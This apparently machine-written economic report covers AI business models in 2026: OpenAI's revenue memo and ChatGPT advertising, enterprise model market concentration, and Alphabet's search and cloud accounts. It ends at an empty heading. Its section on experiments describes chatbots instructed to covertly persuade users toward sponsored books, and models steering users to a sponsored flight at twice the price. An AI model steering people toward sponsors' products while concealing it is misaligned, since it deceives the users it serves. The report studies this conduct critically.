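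On 3 December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue". Bloomberg saw the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report. Time-discounted revenue counts money expected in the future at less than its face value. At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, for example, $120 due in a year counts as $100 today. Brockman called the number of weekly users a proxy metric, because users "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also wrote that most projects should aim for results within about six months, since "two years is an eternity in AI".

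Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, reports that OpenAI will keep its free and cheap plans under the memo, but will sometimes build new capabilities for people and companies who can pay before it can offer them to everyone. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company still plans to increase its number of weekly users.

Free users might have to wait for new models because they bring in much less revenue than subscribers. An American on the Go plan pays $96 a year, about 38 times the $2.50 that advertising earns from the average weekly user. Computing is limited, and according to 凤凰网 the memo argued that greater efficiency would free more of it to generate revenue. When a new model is expensive to run, OpenAI has a clear reason to offer it to paying customers first. Advertising revenue weakens that reason only a little.

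The memo also bears on OpenAI's promises about advertising. In August the company had written that protecting users' trust "remains our North Star". Brockman used the term for the most important business metric, which could still rank below a principle, and he told staff to resist pressures that would get in the way of OpenAI's mission. Even so, an employee considering a more profitable but more intrusive kind of advertisement now has to choose between that metric and users' trust. The six-month horizon makes this conflict worse, because new revenue shows up immediately and a loss of trust might take years to appear.

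### Wider access or distorted answers

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it lets people who cannot pay use better AI. More than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have no subscription, and someone has to pay for the computing they use. If an average answer costs one cent, $2.50 a year pays for 250 answers, or about five a week. OpenAI's current limits support the argument to some extent, since free users who accept advertisements get more messages and tools than those who refuse them. Without advertising, OpenAI might well put all free users on the lower limit.

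The argument is weaker for the poorest users. Advertisers pay for expected sales, so people who can't afford $8 a month are generally worth less to them too. Their access would depend on OpenAI continuing to subsidize it with revenue from richer users. Broadcasters and search engines have long provided this kind of subsidy, but a company that bases its decisions on revenue has less reason to subsidize users who will probably never bring in much.

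Critics of advertising in chatbots worry mostly that it will influence the answers. A chatbot that recommends a product sounds like an adviser, and users can't easily tell whether the advice serves them or a sponsor. OpenAI's separation of systems addresses the crudest problem, in which an advertiser pays to change an answer. It protects less against pressure from within OpenAI, which could train or instruct its models in ways that happen to make conversations more commercial, without any advertiser asking. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. OpenAI has also said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, and a format that blends in better will usually be harder to keep separate from the answers.

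Anthropic made this worry the subject of a $14 million Super Bowl campaign in February. Its slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026). The pledge gives users a clear alternative, but it costs Anthropic little. If the company had 100 million free users and could earn $2.50 a year from advertising to each, it would be giving up $250 million a year, less than a day and a half of its sales in the third quarter. A business without advertising can still have bad incentives, since a developer that charges by the token earns more when its models' answers are longer than necessary.

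### Experiments on sponsored answers

The best evidence on how sponsored content affects users comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five advanced models. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so a reader choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. A participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no favouring.

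| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

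Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, which the warning and labels did not significantly reduce. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than placement alone, and few participants noticed.

ChatGPT's advertisements appear below an answer that they are not supposed to influence. They are closest to the second row, but even there the sponsored books were among the chatbot's own recommendations. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI's present advertisements change many decisions. It does show how much an advertising business could gain by letting advertisements shape the answers, since persuasion by the chatbot more than doubled how often people chose sponsored books. It also suggests that OpenAI's promise to label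 advertisements protects users much less than its promise to keep answers independent of them.

The harm to participants was less obvious. They could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When they learned which books had been promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the rest on average, and choosing a poor e-book does little harm. An expensive loan whose lender had paid for the recommendation would be worse than the average loan, and choosing it would do the borrower much more harm.

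A test with flights had more at stake, though it measured models' recommendations rather than people's purchases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator, the company that deploys the model. A replication with ten open models came within about four percentage points of the original central estimate. The paper also found that users can protect themselves by asking for a comparison table, although this helps only those who already suspect a problem.

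*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey in which 64.6 per cent of respondents called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2 per cent called them acceptable. The survey had only 48 respondents, and the question was about advertisements inside answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that advertisements had no effect on the company's own measures of trust and that few users dismissed them. These results are reassuring only if users can reliably tell when advertising has affected them, and Salvi and colleagues' participants mostly could not.

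Other companies have different rules about where advertisements can appear. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google's advertisements can appear within its AI-written search summaries in some markets. Advertisements can also reach a model through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined servers that connect models to such tools and found some that put advertisements into the results the model reads. A chatbot using one of these tools could pass on a sponsored suggestion even if its developer had sold no advertising.

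## The market for AI models sold to businesses: shares, prices and switching

The best-known estimates of whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads in selling AI models to businesses come from the companies' own investors. In December 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of US business spending on models at 40 per cent and OpenAI's at 27 per cent. Less than two months later Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share among large companies at about 56 per cent. The estimates differ on which company leads, at least partly because they cover different buyers, but both show a market with very few sellers.

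### What each source measures

For their report *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 US decision-makers for Menlo. They asked how much of each company's AI work ran on each model, gave more weight to heavier users, and compared the results with published accounts where they could. The shares cover spending through APIs, which let a customer's own software call a model.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The survey left out AI coding start-ups, which use a great many tokens, and the survey company did not choose respondents at random. Leaving out start-ups can change which supplier leads. If large companies spent $34 million with OpenAI and $10 million with Anthropic, while start-ups spent $4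 million and $32 million respectively, OpenAI would lead among large companies but Anthropic would lead overall, by $42 million to $38 million.

Both investors gain if customers believe that their company is winning, so it is useful to have revenue as an independent check. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annual run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion, and much of it came from consumers. Anthropic's investors are therefore very unlikely to have invented its lead among businesses in autumn 2026, although this comparison can't confirm its exact share.

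Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from its customers' purchases rather than from a survey. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. As Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*, it counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for AI during the month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $2 million bill. According to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 44.8 per cent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Marshall (2026) points out in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that Ramp's data leave out large companies that use other payment providers, many of which buy models on negotiated contracts or through cloud companies.

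A supplier's share of users can differ greatly from its share of spending. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68 per cent of the organisations it surveyed used Google Cloud or Gemini, Google's model, for AI in production, against 41 per cent for OpenAI. Menlo's latest estimate of Google's share of API spending is only 9 per cent. The two figures are compatible because a company can rent Google's computers without spending much on Gemini.

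### The concentration index

The latest edition of Menlo Ventures' survey, *2026* (2026), makes it possible to calculate the HHI over three years. It covered about 400 US decision-makers in September 2026, who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The mid-2025 figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

| Menlo's estimate for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All others | HHI (minimum) |
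|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2,693 |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 2,130 |
| November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 4,067 |

For 2026 the sum is 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067. The index is a minimum because Menlo does not give a separate share for every small developer. In 2026 the other developers held the remaining 5 per cent, which could add at most 25 points. The mid-2025 figure includes 9 per cent for Meta's Llama.

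The index was above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800 throughout and is now more than twice that level. Andreessen Horowitz's survey also puts it above the threshold, but with OpenAI as the leader, whose 56 per cent share alone contributes 3,136 points. The executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares would give an index of at least 3,457.

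A broader market definition lowers the concentration figure. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 per cent of all business spending on deployed AI, including applications, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. If each had an equal share of 23 per cent, the three would contribute only 1,587 points. The case for calling the market highly concentrated is therefore clearest for models alone, which application companies must buy however crowded their own market is.

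### A small group of heavy buyers

Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the median firm in the top 1 per cent of spenders paid $10,200 per employee for AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. The heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Kharazian has not seen such a concentration risk in any other kind of software that Ramp tracks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*.

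The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from its largest customers depends on who is counted as a customer. *AI交易裂缝扩大*, by 许, cites an estimate by the data company YipitData that the top 1 per cent of customers supplied 46 per cent of revenue in August, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. In Anthropic's accounts, which include individuals, about 0.03 per cent of customers provide 74 per cent of revenue.

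Concentration among buyers has different effects from concentration among sellers. One per cent of 85,000 businesses is 850 companies. If they were equal in size and together supplied 80 per cent of revenue, each would supply less than 0.1 per cent, and the HHI of buyers would be about 8. A company of that size has little bargaining power, because the seller would lose little revenue if it left. Only the very largest customers, such as the two that 许 says supplied almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, can demand special terms.

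These 850 companies are alike and may cut their spending at the same time, which is a risk for the sellers. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), median spending in the top 1 per cent fell 9.7 per cent in August. If every company in the group had cut its spending by that much, the developers would have lost almost 8 per cent of their business revenue. The fall did not last, and Ramp suggested that engineers' summer holidays explained part of it. But a year of lower investment in start-ups could have a larger effect.

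### Why few firms supply leading models

A leading model costs a lot to develop but relatively little to run for one more customer. Korinek and Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that these economies of scale, and the need for computing, data and skilled staff, could make the market more concentrated. They described competition at the time as fierce but worried that the market might later tip towards one or a few firms.

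Fixed costs limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to keep a model competitive, and a developer keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. It then needs $12.5 billion in annual sales to break even, so a $50 billion market could support four such developers. If the market grew to $200 billion, it could support sixteen.

However, developers choose how much to spend, and when the best model wins most of the business, a larger market justifies spending more to build it. If each developer raised its spending to $40 billion, it would need $50 billion in sales, and the $200 billion market would again have room for only four. Rapid growth therefore need not bring in more competitors. The economist John Sutton described this mechanism in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), for spending on advertising or research.

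The past year fits Sutton's account quite well. Menlo estimates that business spending on deployed AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion a year, yet the index for models also rose. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a summary of Menlo's report, says developers were spending $102.5 billion a year on building models. But one year of survey data is a weak test, and Anthropic may simply have had the best product for coding, which is the largest use.

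A leading supplier can also gain an advantage from customers' use of its product. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms whose products improve as customers use them, and distinguishes two kinds of learning. Under across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, which helps the firm with the most customers attract more. For example, if a thousand companies correct a customer-service model's mistakes, the next company gets a better model. Under within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, which gives that customer a reason to stay. This happens when an agent learns one company's rules on refunds, for instance.

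The size of these advantages depends on the shape of the learning curve. If a model learns most of what it can from its first million conversations, a smaller rival soon catches up. Business customers can also weaken across-user learning by forbidding a developer to train on their data. Across-user learning does not seem to have protected early leaders. OpenAI had half of this market in 2023 and still lost first place, even though its larger share of use should have given it more to learn from.

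Fixed costs also make close competition difficult to sustain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top models was shrinking, which put more competitive pressure on cost and reliability. If two models were equally good, their developers would tend to undercut each other until prices approached the cost of running the models, and neither would recover its development costs. A developer that doesn't stay ahead, make its product different or make customers reluctant to leave may eventually drop out, leaving the market more concentrated.

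### Changes of leader and multiple suppliers

Customers have moved quickly so far. In January 2026, 19.5 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 35.9 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April Anthropic was ahead, with 34.4 per cent to OpenAI's 32.3 per cent (Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). In September, spending on OpenAI's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 at OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose, according to Marshall. Menlo estimates that Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in a year.

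These moves are good evidence that no single firm's position is secure, but weaker evidence that the market is open, because much of the business has moved between the same few firms. The combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 67 to 86 per cent across Menlo's last two surveys. The main sign of a new competitor is SpaceXAI, which gained 2.2 percentage points among Ramp's customers in October alone. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down.

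Many businesses have more than one supplier. In Ramp's October figures, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for AI. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of large companies were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier.

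Using several AI suppliers, known as multi-homing, reduces a supplier's power only if the customer can move the same task between models. Wang and colleagues found that companies often use different models for different jobs, with OpenAI strong in general chatbots and Anthropic in software development. A bank that uses one for customer service and the other for code has two suppliers but perhaps no easy substitute for either. Still, the bank already has contracts with both and staff who know their products, so moving a task from one to the other would be easier than moving it to a new supplier.

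### Price cuts and resistance to bills

The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. It fell another 21 per cent in the month before the November report by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that businesses were starting to treat tokens more like a commodity.

Part of this decline came from customers choosing cheaper models. The share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month, and some companies made a standard model the default for all staff. If advanced models cost $1.00 per million tokens and standard ones $0.40, that shift alone would lower the average price from about 72 to 67 cents. Developers also cut their prices. In late July OpenAI reduced the price of two models by up to 80 per cent, and Anthropic's reductions and discounts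 lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Customers had good reason to economise. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported that Uber limited its employees' use of AI after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in four months. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of organisations that considered the cost per million tokens when choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11 per cent in August to 23 per cent in September. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 per cent in October. Prices fell 21 per cent over roughly the same period, which implies that these customers bought about 29 per cent more tokens.

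Falling prices help customers but do not prove that sellers lack market power, which depends on the gap between price and cost. If the cost of processing a million tokens fell from 25 cents to 10 cents while the price fell from $1.15 to $0.68, the seller's margin would rise from 78 to 85 per cent. Customers responded to high bills by using cheaper models, and developers then reduced prices instead of relying on customers' loyalty. These responses are better evidence about market power than falling prices alone.

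For difficult work, many buyers still pay much more for the best models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compares July list prices for a million tokens of output, which ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook argues that token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because failed attempts have to be repeated. If a $2 attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time and a $6 attempt 90 per cent of the time, the average cost per success is $10 for the cheap model and $6.67 for the expensive one. A developer with the only model that does a job reliably has some market power over that job, at least until a rival catches up.

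### Open-weight models

Businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models in 2026 and about $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳. Over the year to September, open-weight models' share of US businesses' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. At these prices, 19 per cent of tokens comes to about 4 per cent of spending. A concentration index based on spending therefore understates how much businesses use open-weight models.

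Chinese developers received 89 per cent of the spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi models alone received 61 per cent. A year earlier, Tully and colleagues had put the Chinese share of businesses' open-weight use at about 10 per cent. Kimi's share gives Moonshot less power than the same share would give the developer of a closed model, because other companies can run a model once its parameters are published, subject to its licence, and compete on price. Customers can switch hosts and keep the same model.

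So far, most businesses that use open-weight models also use closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) estimated the use of open-weight models from payments to platforms that offer many models. In June, 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform. Their median spending was 23 times that of the typical AI customer, and 96.4 per cent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The measure is rough because the platforms also sell closed models and some companies run open-weight models on their own machines.

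Chinese models look much stronger in OpenRouter's data. *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026) reports that they had more token use there than American models for 27 weeks in a row. But more than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, and large companies often buy elsewhere.

An open-weight model can restrain prices without winning many customers, as long as customers could switch to it. 许 noted that OpenAI cut prices by up to 80 per cent within three days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. The timing does not prove that the release caused the cuts, but they applied to OpenAI's cheaper models, for which an open-weight rival would be the closest substitute. Ramp, discussing the June data, had taken the lack of broad price cuts as a sign that American developers were not yet losing much business.

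This restraint is weaker for customers who need the best model or cannot use a Chinese one. Adapting an open-weight model also takes skill. Only 10 per cent of AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further, up from 6 per cent in 2025, and 91 per cent of those relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网.

### What could make customers stay

Switching suppliers is easy when a customer's software just sends a question to a model and gets an answer. It is harder when the supplier also runs the customer's agents. A company with many agents needs a system to control which agents exist, what files and tools each may use, and what happens when a step fails. If a model developer provides this system, a company that changes supplier has to rebuild the permissions and procedures as well as replace the model.

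The cost of moving can keep a company from switching to a cheaper rival. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month and a rival offers equally good service for $80,000. If moving costs $60,000, the company recovers it in three months. If the company's agents have two years of stored instructions, corrections and records, and moving them costs $600,000, recovery takes thirty months. By then the rival may no longer be cheaper. Within-user learning matters most here, because the company loses more by leaving as its agents accumulate more knowledge of it.

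Marshall reports on a VentureBeat survey from August in which 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. About a quarter of respondents expected a model provider to run their main system for controlling agents by the end of 2026, while a third expected to combine a provider's system with an outside one. The main concern about giving a model provider this control was inflexibility across models and tools for 28 per cent of respondents, and lock-in for 16 per cent. The leading platform changed between surveys, but so did the sample, so these changes are weak evidence of how easily companies switch.

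Model developers are also taking over the applications through which customers use models. Menlo estimates that annual sales of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion, or 70 per cent of the market for AI coding tools. Programmers can change models without leaving an independent tool such as Cursor, but those who use a model developer's own tool may also have to learn a new program, which makes switching somewhat harder.

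Contracts can discourage switching more directly. Suppose a company has signed one of Anthropic's minimum-spend contracts, for $10 million a year, and uses the full amount. A rival offers to do $3 million of that work for $2 million. If the company accepts, it still owes Anthropic $10 million and pays $12 million in total, so it refuses even though the rival's price is a third lower. The rival would have to do the work for free to win it before the contract ends.

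Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) found that the average AI contract grew from $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025, and projected $1 million for 2026. These figures include many products other than models, and larger contracts aren't necessarily longer. Most of Anthropic's sales still come without long-term commitments.

### Signs of lasting market power

Like current profits, current losses are weak evidence about a developer's market power, because a developer that loses money may be selling cheaply to attract customers it can charge more later. A developer would show market power more clearly if it kept both its customers and its prices while its models lagged behind rivals' for a year. The opposite has happened in the past three years. OpenAI and then Google lost large shares of the market, and growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed in 2026 when their newest models compared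 poorly with rivals'.

Comparing prices at renewal with those for new customers is another way to test whether switching costs are high. If they are, a developer can offer new customers a discount and charge existing ones more for the same service. Suppose two companies run the same number of agents, but one is signing its first contract and the other has three years of records on the platform. If customers like the second regularly pay 30 per cent more, switching costs are the likely reason. Outsiders would find this hard to observe because prices are negotiated in private, although a regulator could demand the contracts.

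If SpaceXAI or an open-weight developer matched the leaders' quality at a lower price and still won few of their customers, that would suggest the leaders had become hard to displace. The evidence so far suggests that the leaders have limited market power over routine work and more over the hardest tasks, where few models are good enough. Agent platforms could increase that power even if no developer's market share rises, because rivals would have to spend more to win the same customers.

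## Alphabet: search advertising beside a fast-growing cloud business

Alphabet, Google's parent company, sells more advertising than any other company. It also owns Google Cloud, which rents computing power to businesses and sells them AI models and chips. Alphabet publishes separate figures for the two businesses, so its accounts are a good place to check whether AI sales are weakening the advertising-funded model.

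Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 25 per cent from a year earlier. The table's figures for that quarter come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026). The year-earlier figures come from investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025) and Alphabet's own release (2025). The shares and each line's contribution to total growth are calculated from those figures. "Network" means advertisements Google sells on other companies' sites and apps.

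| Third quarter | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion | Growth | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | 56.6 | 63.4 | 12% | 55.3% | 49.7% | 27% |
| YouTube advertising | 10.3 | 11.2 | 9% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 4% |
| Network | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1% | 7.2% | 5.8% | under 1% |
| *All advertising* | 74.2 | 82.0 | 11% | 72.5% | 64.3% | 31% |
| Cloud | 15.2 | 30.7 | 103% | 14.8% | 24.1% | 62% |
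| Subscriptions, devices and other | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15% | 12.7% | 11.7% | 8% |

Advertising's share of revenue fell by about eight percentage points while advertising revenue rose by $7.8 billion, so the erosion so far is relative, not absolute. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relayed a New York Times report that search had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, and presented this as part of a grim picture. But search's share fell entirely because of Cloud's growth. If Cloud had grown only as fast as advertising, search would have supplied about 56 per cent of revenue, slightly more than a year earlier.

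Growth looks weaker from one quarter to the next. Search revenue in the second quarter was $63.3 billion, according to PPC Land, so it hardly changed in three months. Google's reported growth rates imply that search revenue rose by 4 or 5 per cent between the same two quarters of 2025. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, but year-on-year growth can look healthy for some time after revenue stops rising.

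### Advertisements in AI answers

Google has added AI to its search engine in two main ways. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the usual links. AI Mode is a version of search that gives users a written answer and lets them ask follow-up questions. Google opened AI Mode to all users in the United States in May 2025, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026).

Searches show advertisements mainly when someone wants to sell something to the person searching. An AI summary that answers "capital of Mongolia" costs Google almost no advertising revenue, because few advertisers would bid on that search. Many would bid on "cheap car insurance", so a summary there could be expensive, and Google has been extending AI Overviews to more commercial searches. In July its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, called the earnings from searches with AI Overviews encouraging,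 as PPC Land reported. In October, however, he told investors that searches in AI Mode earn less than ordinary ones. Google has not published the size of the gap.

Google is trying to close this gap by showing more advertisements. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes an AI Mode answer for shoppers with four sponsored placements. In the United States, Google is also introducing "multi-turn" advertisements, which can appear as a conversation continues. In late October it brought AI Mode advertisements to ten more countries. These steps suggest that some of the gap exists because the format is new, but some of it may be harder to close. Someone buying a tent might once have searched for "four-person tent", then "tent waterproof rating", then "tents under $200", and Google could have held an auction each time. In AI Mode the same person can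 ask all of this in one question and may not need to click on anything afterwards.

But long questions also help advertisers. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says AI Mode searches are about three times as long as traditional ones on average. As with ChatGPT, the extra detail can help match an advertisement to a likely buyer, so Google could earn more per click in AI Mode even if people click less often.

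AI Mode can increase Google's earnings even if it earns less per search, as long as enough of its searches would not have happened otherwise. For example, if an ordinary search earns four cents and an AI Mode search earns two, 300 AI Mode searches earn $6. If 100 of them replaced ordinary searches and the rest were additional, Google gave up $4 and is $2 better off. If 200 of them replaced ordinary searches, it gave up $8 and is $2 worse off. Google has said that AI is adding searches, and total searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, but it has not said how many AI Mode searches are additional.

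Some advertisers have already cut back on search. Landymore cites Marshall Evans, a marketer who over the past year has cut one client's spending on search advertisements from $2,000 to $500 a month and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. Even so, total advertiser spending on Google search rose by 12 per cent.

### Fewer extra clicks, at higher prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing makes it possible to divide the growth of search into volume and price. As Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported, paid clicks rose 8 per cent from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the growth in revenue:

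1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12

Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11 per cent and the cost per click again rose 4 per cent. Clicks must therefore have grown by about 12 or 13 per cent in the first half of the year. The cost per click rose at about the same rate throughout, so nearly all of the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks.

People probably now click on ads in a smaller share of their searches. Pichai did not say how fast searches grew, but if they grew by 15 per cent, for example, clicks per search fell by about 6 per cent. This would fit Schindler's explanation that AI Mode held back growth.

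We cannot tell from the click figures how much of the slowdown AI caused. They also cover advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, where the trend may be different. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, notes that AI Mode was only one of the reasons given. The preceding quarters were also unusually strong. Search revenue grew 14.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, then 17, 19 and 17 per cent in the next three quarters, before growth slowed to 12 per cent. That is much closer to the rate a year ago than to the peak, but analysts had expected 15 per cent, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

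The rise in the cost per click is not clearly good news either, because the figure averages very different clicks. If advertisers buy 50 clicks at $1 and 50 at $3, the average is $2. If AI answers then eliminate ten of the $1 clicks, the average rises to $2.11, even though Google loses $10 and no advertiser pays more per click. A rising price can also mean that advertisers are competing harder for fewer clicks. In both cases the higher price partly obscures the loss of clicks. Something similar may be happening in the Network business, where the number of advertisements shown fell 14 per cent and the price of each rose 14 per cent. One possible cause of the fall is that people who get an answer from Google visit fewer other sites.

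### Capital spending and cash

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026) explained in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that most of this went on data centres, servers and chips for AI. The company's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash, so its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter.

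Part of this shortfall is due to timing. Changes in working capital, such as unsold stock and bills that customers had not yet paid, used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, perhaps because Google now sells complete systems of TPUs, its own AI chips.

However, Alphabet's spending is due to rise much further. It needs to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. It expects to spend $300 billion in 2027, an average of $75 billion a quarter. Without the working-capital changes, its operations would have generated $59.7 billion of cash, but even that is about $15 billion less than the quarterly average for 2027.

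Alphabet's profits do not yet reflect most of this spending, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. This charge, called depreciation, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter. If the equipment bought in that quarter lasts six years on average, it will add about $2.1 billion to costs each quarter over that time. Further quarters of heavy spending will add more. Alphabet will bear these costs even if demand for AI is lower than it expects.

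To pay for all this, Alphabet sold shares, and it announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion this way. It raised another $28.7 billion from new debt in the third quarter. Cash from operations covered 82 per cent of capital spending that quarter, so Luke Lango, a technology analyst whom Gerut quotes, exaggerated when he wrote that Alphabet was now funding its AI expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

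### Whether advertising pays for AI

Most of that cash still comes from Google Services, which contains search, YouTube, the Network business, subscriptions and devices. It made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter, compared with $11.1 billion for Cloud. Advertising is therefore the main source of money for Alphabet's AI spending, but it no longer covers all of it. Capital spending exceeded Google Services' entire operating profit by about $12 billion.

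Cloud can cover its running costs without advertising money. Its operating profit tripled in a year and is now 36% of revenue. But it needs money from the rest of Alphabet to grow this fast. If half of the quarter's capital spending was for Cloud, that was more than twice Cloud's operating profit. The advertising money is more like an investment in Cloud than a permanent subsidy, though the investment could still lose money.

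Cloud's margin may be overstated. The profits of the two divisions add up to $50.3 billion, but Alphabet's total operating profit was $40.6 billion. The difference is costs that Alphabet assigns to neither division, including shared work on AI models. If half of these costs belonged to Cloud, its margin would fall from 36 to about 20 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI have no source of money comparable to Alphabet's search profits. In a slump that forced them to stop building, Alphabet could use those profits to continue, which would make the supply of AI more concentrated. But relying on search profits also makes Alphabet's AI business vulnerable to any serious fall in advertising. Alphabet would then have to borrow more, sell more shares or build less.

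### Cloud's reliance on AI developers

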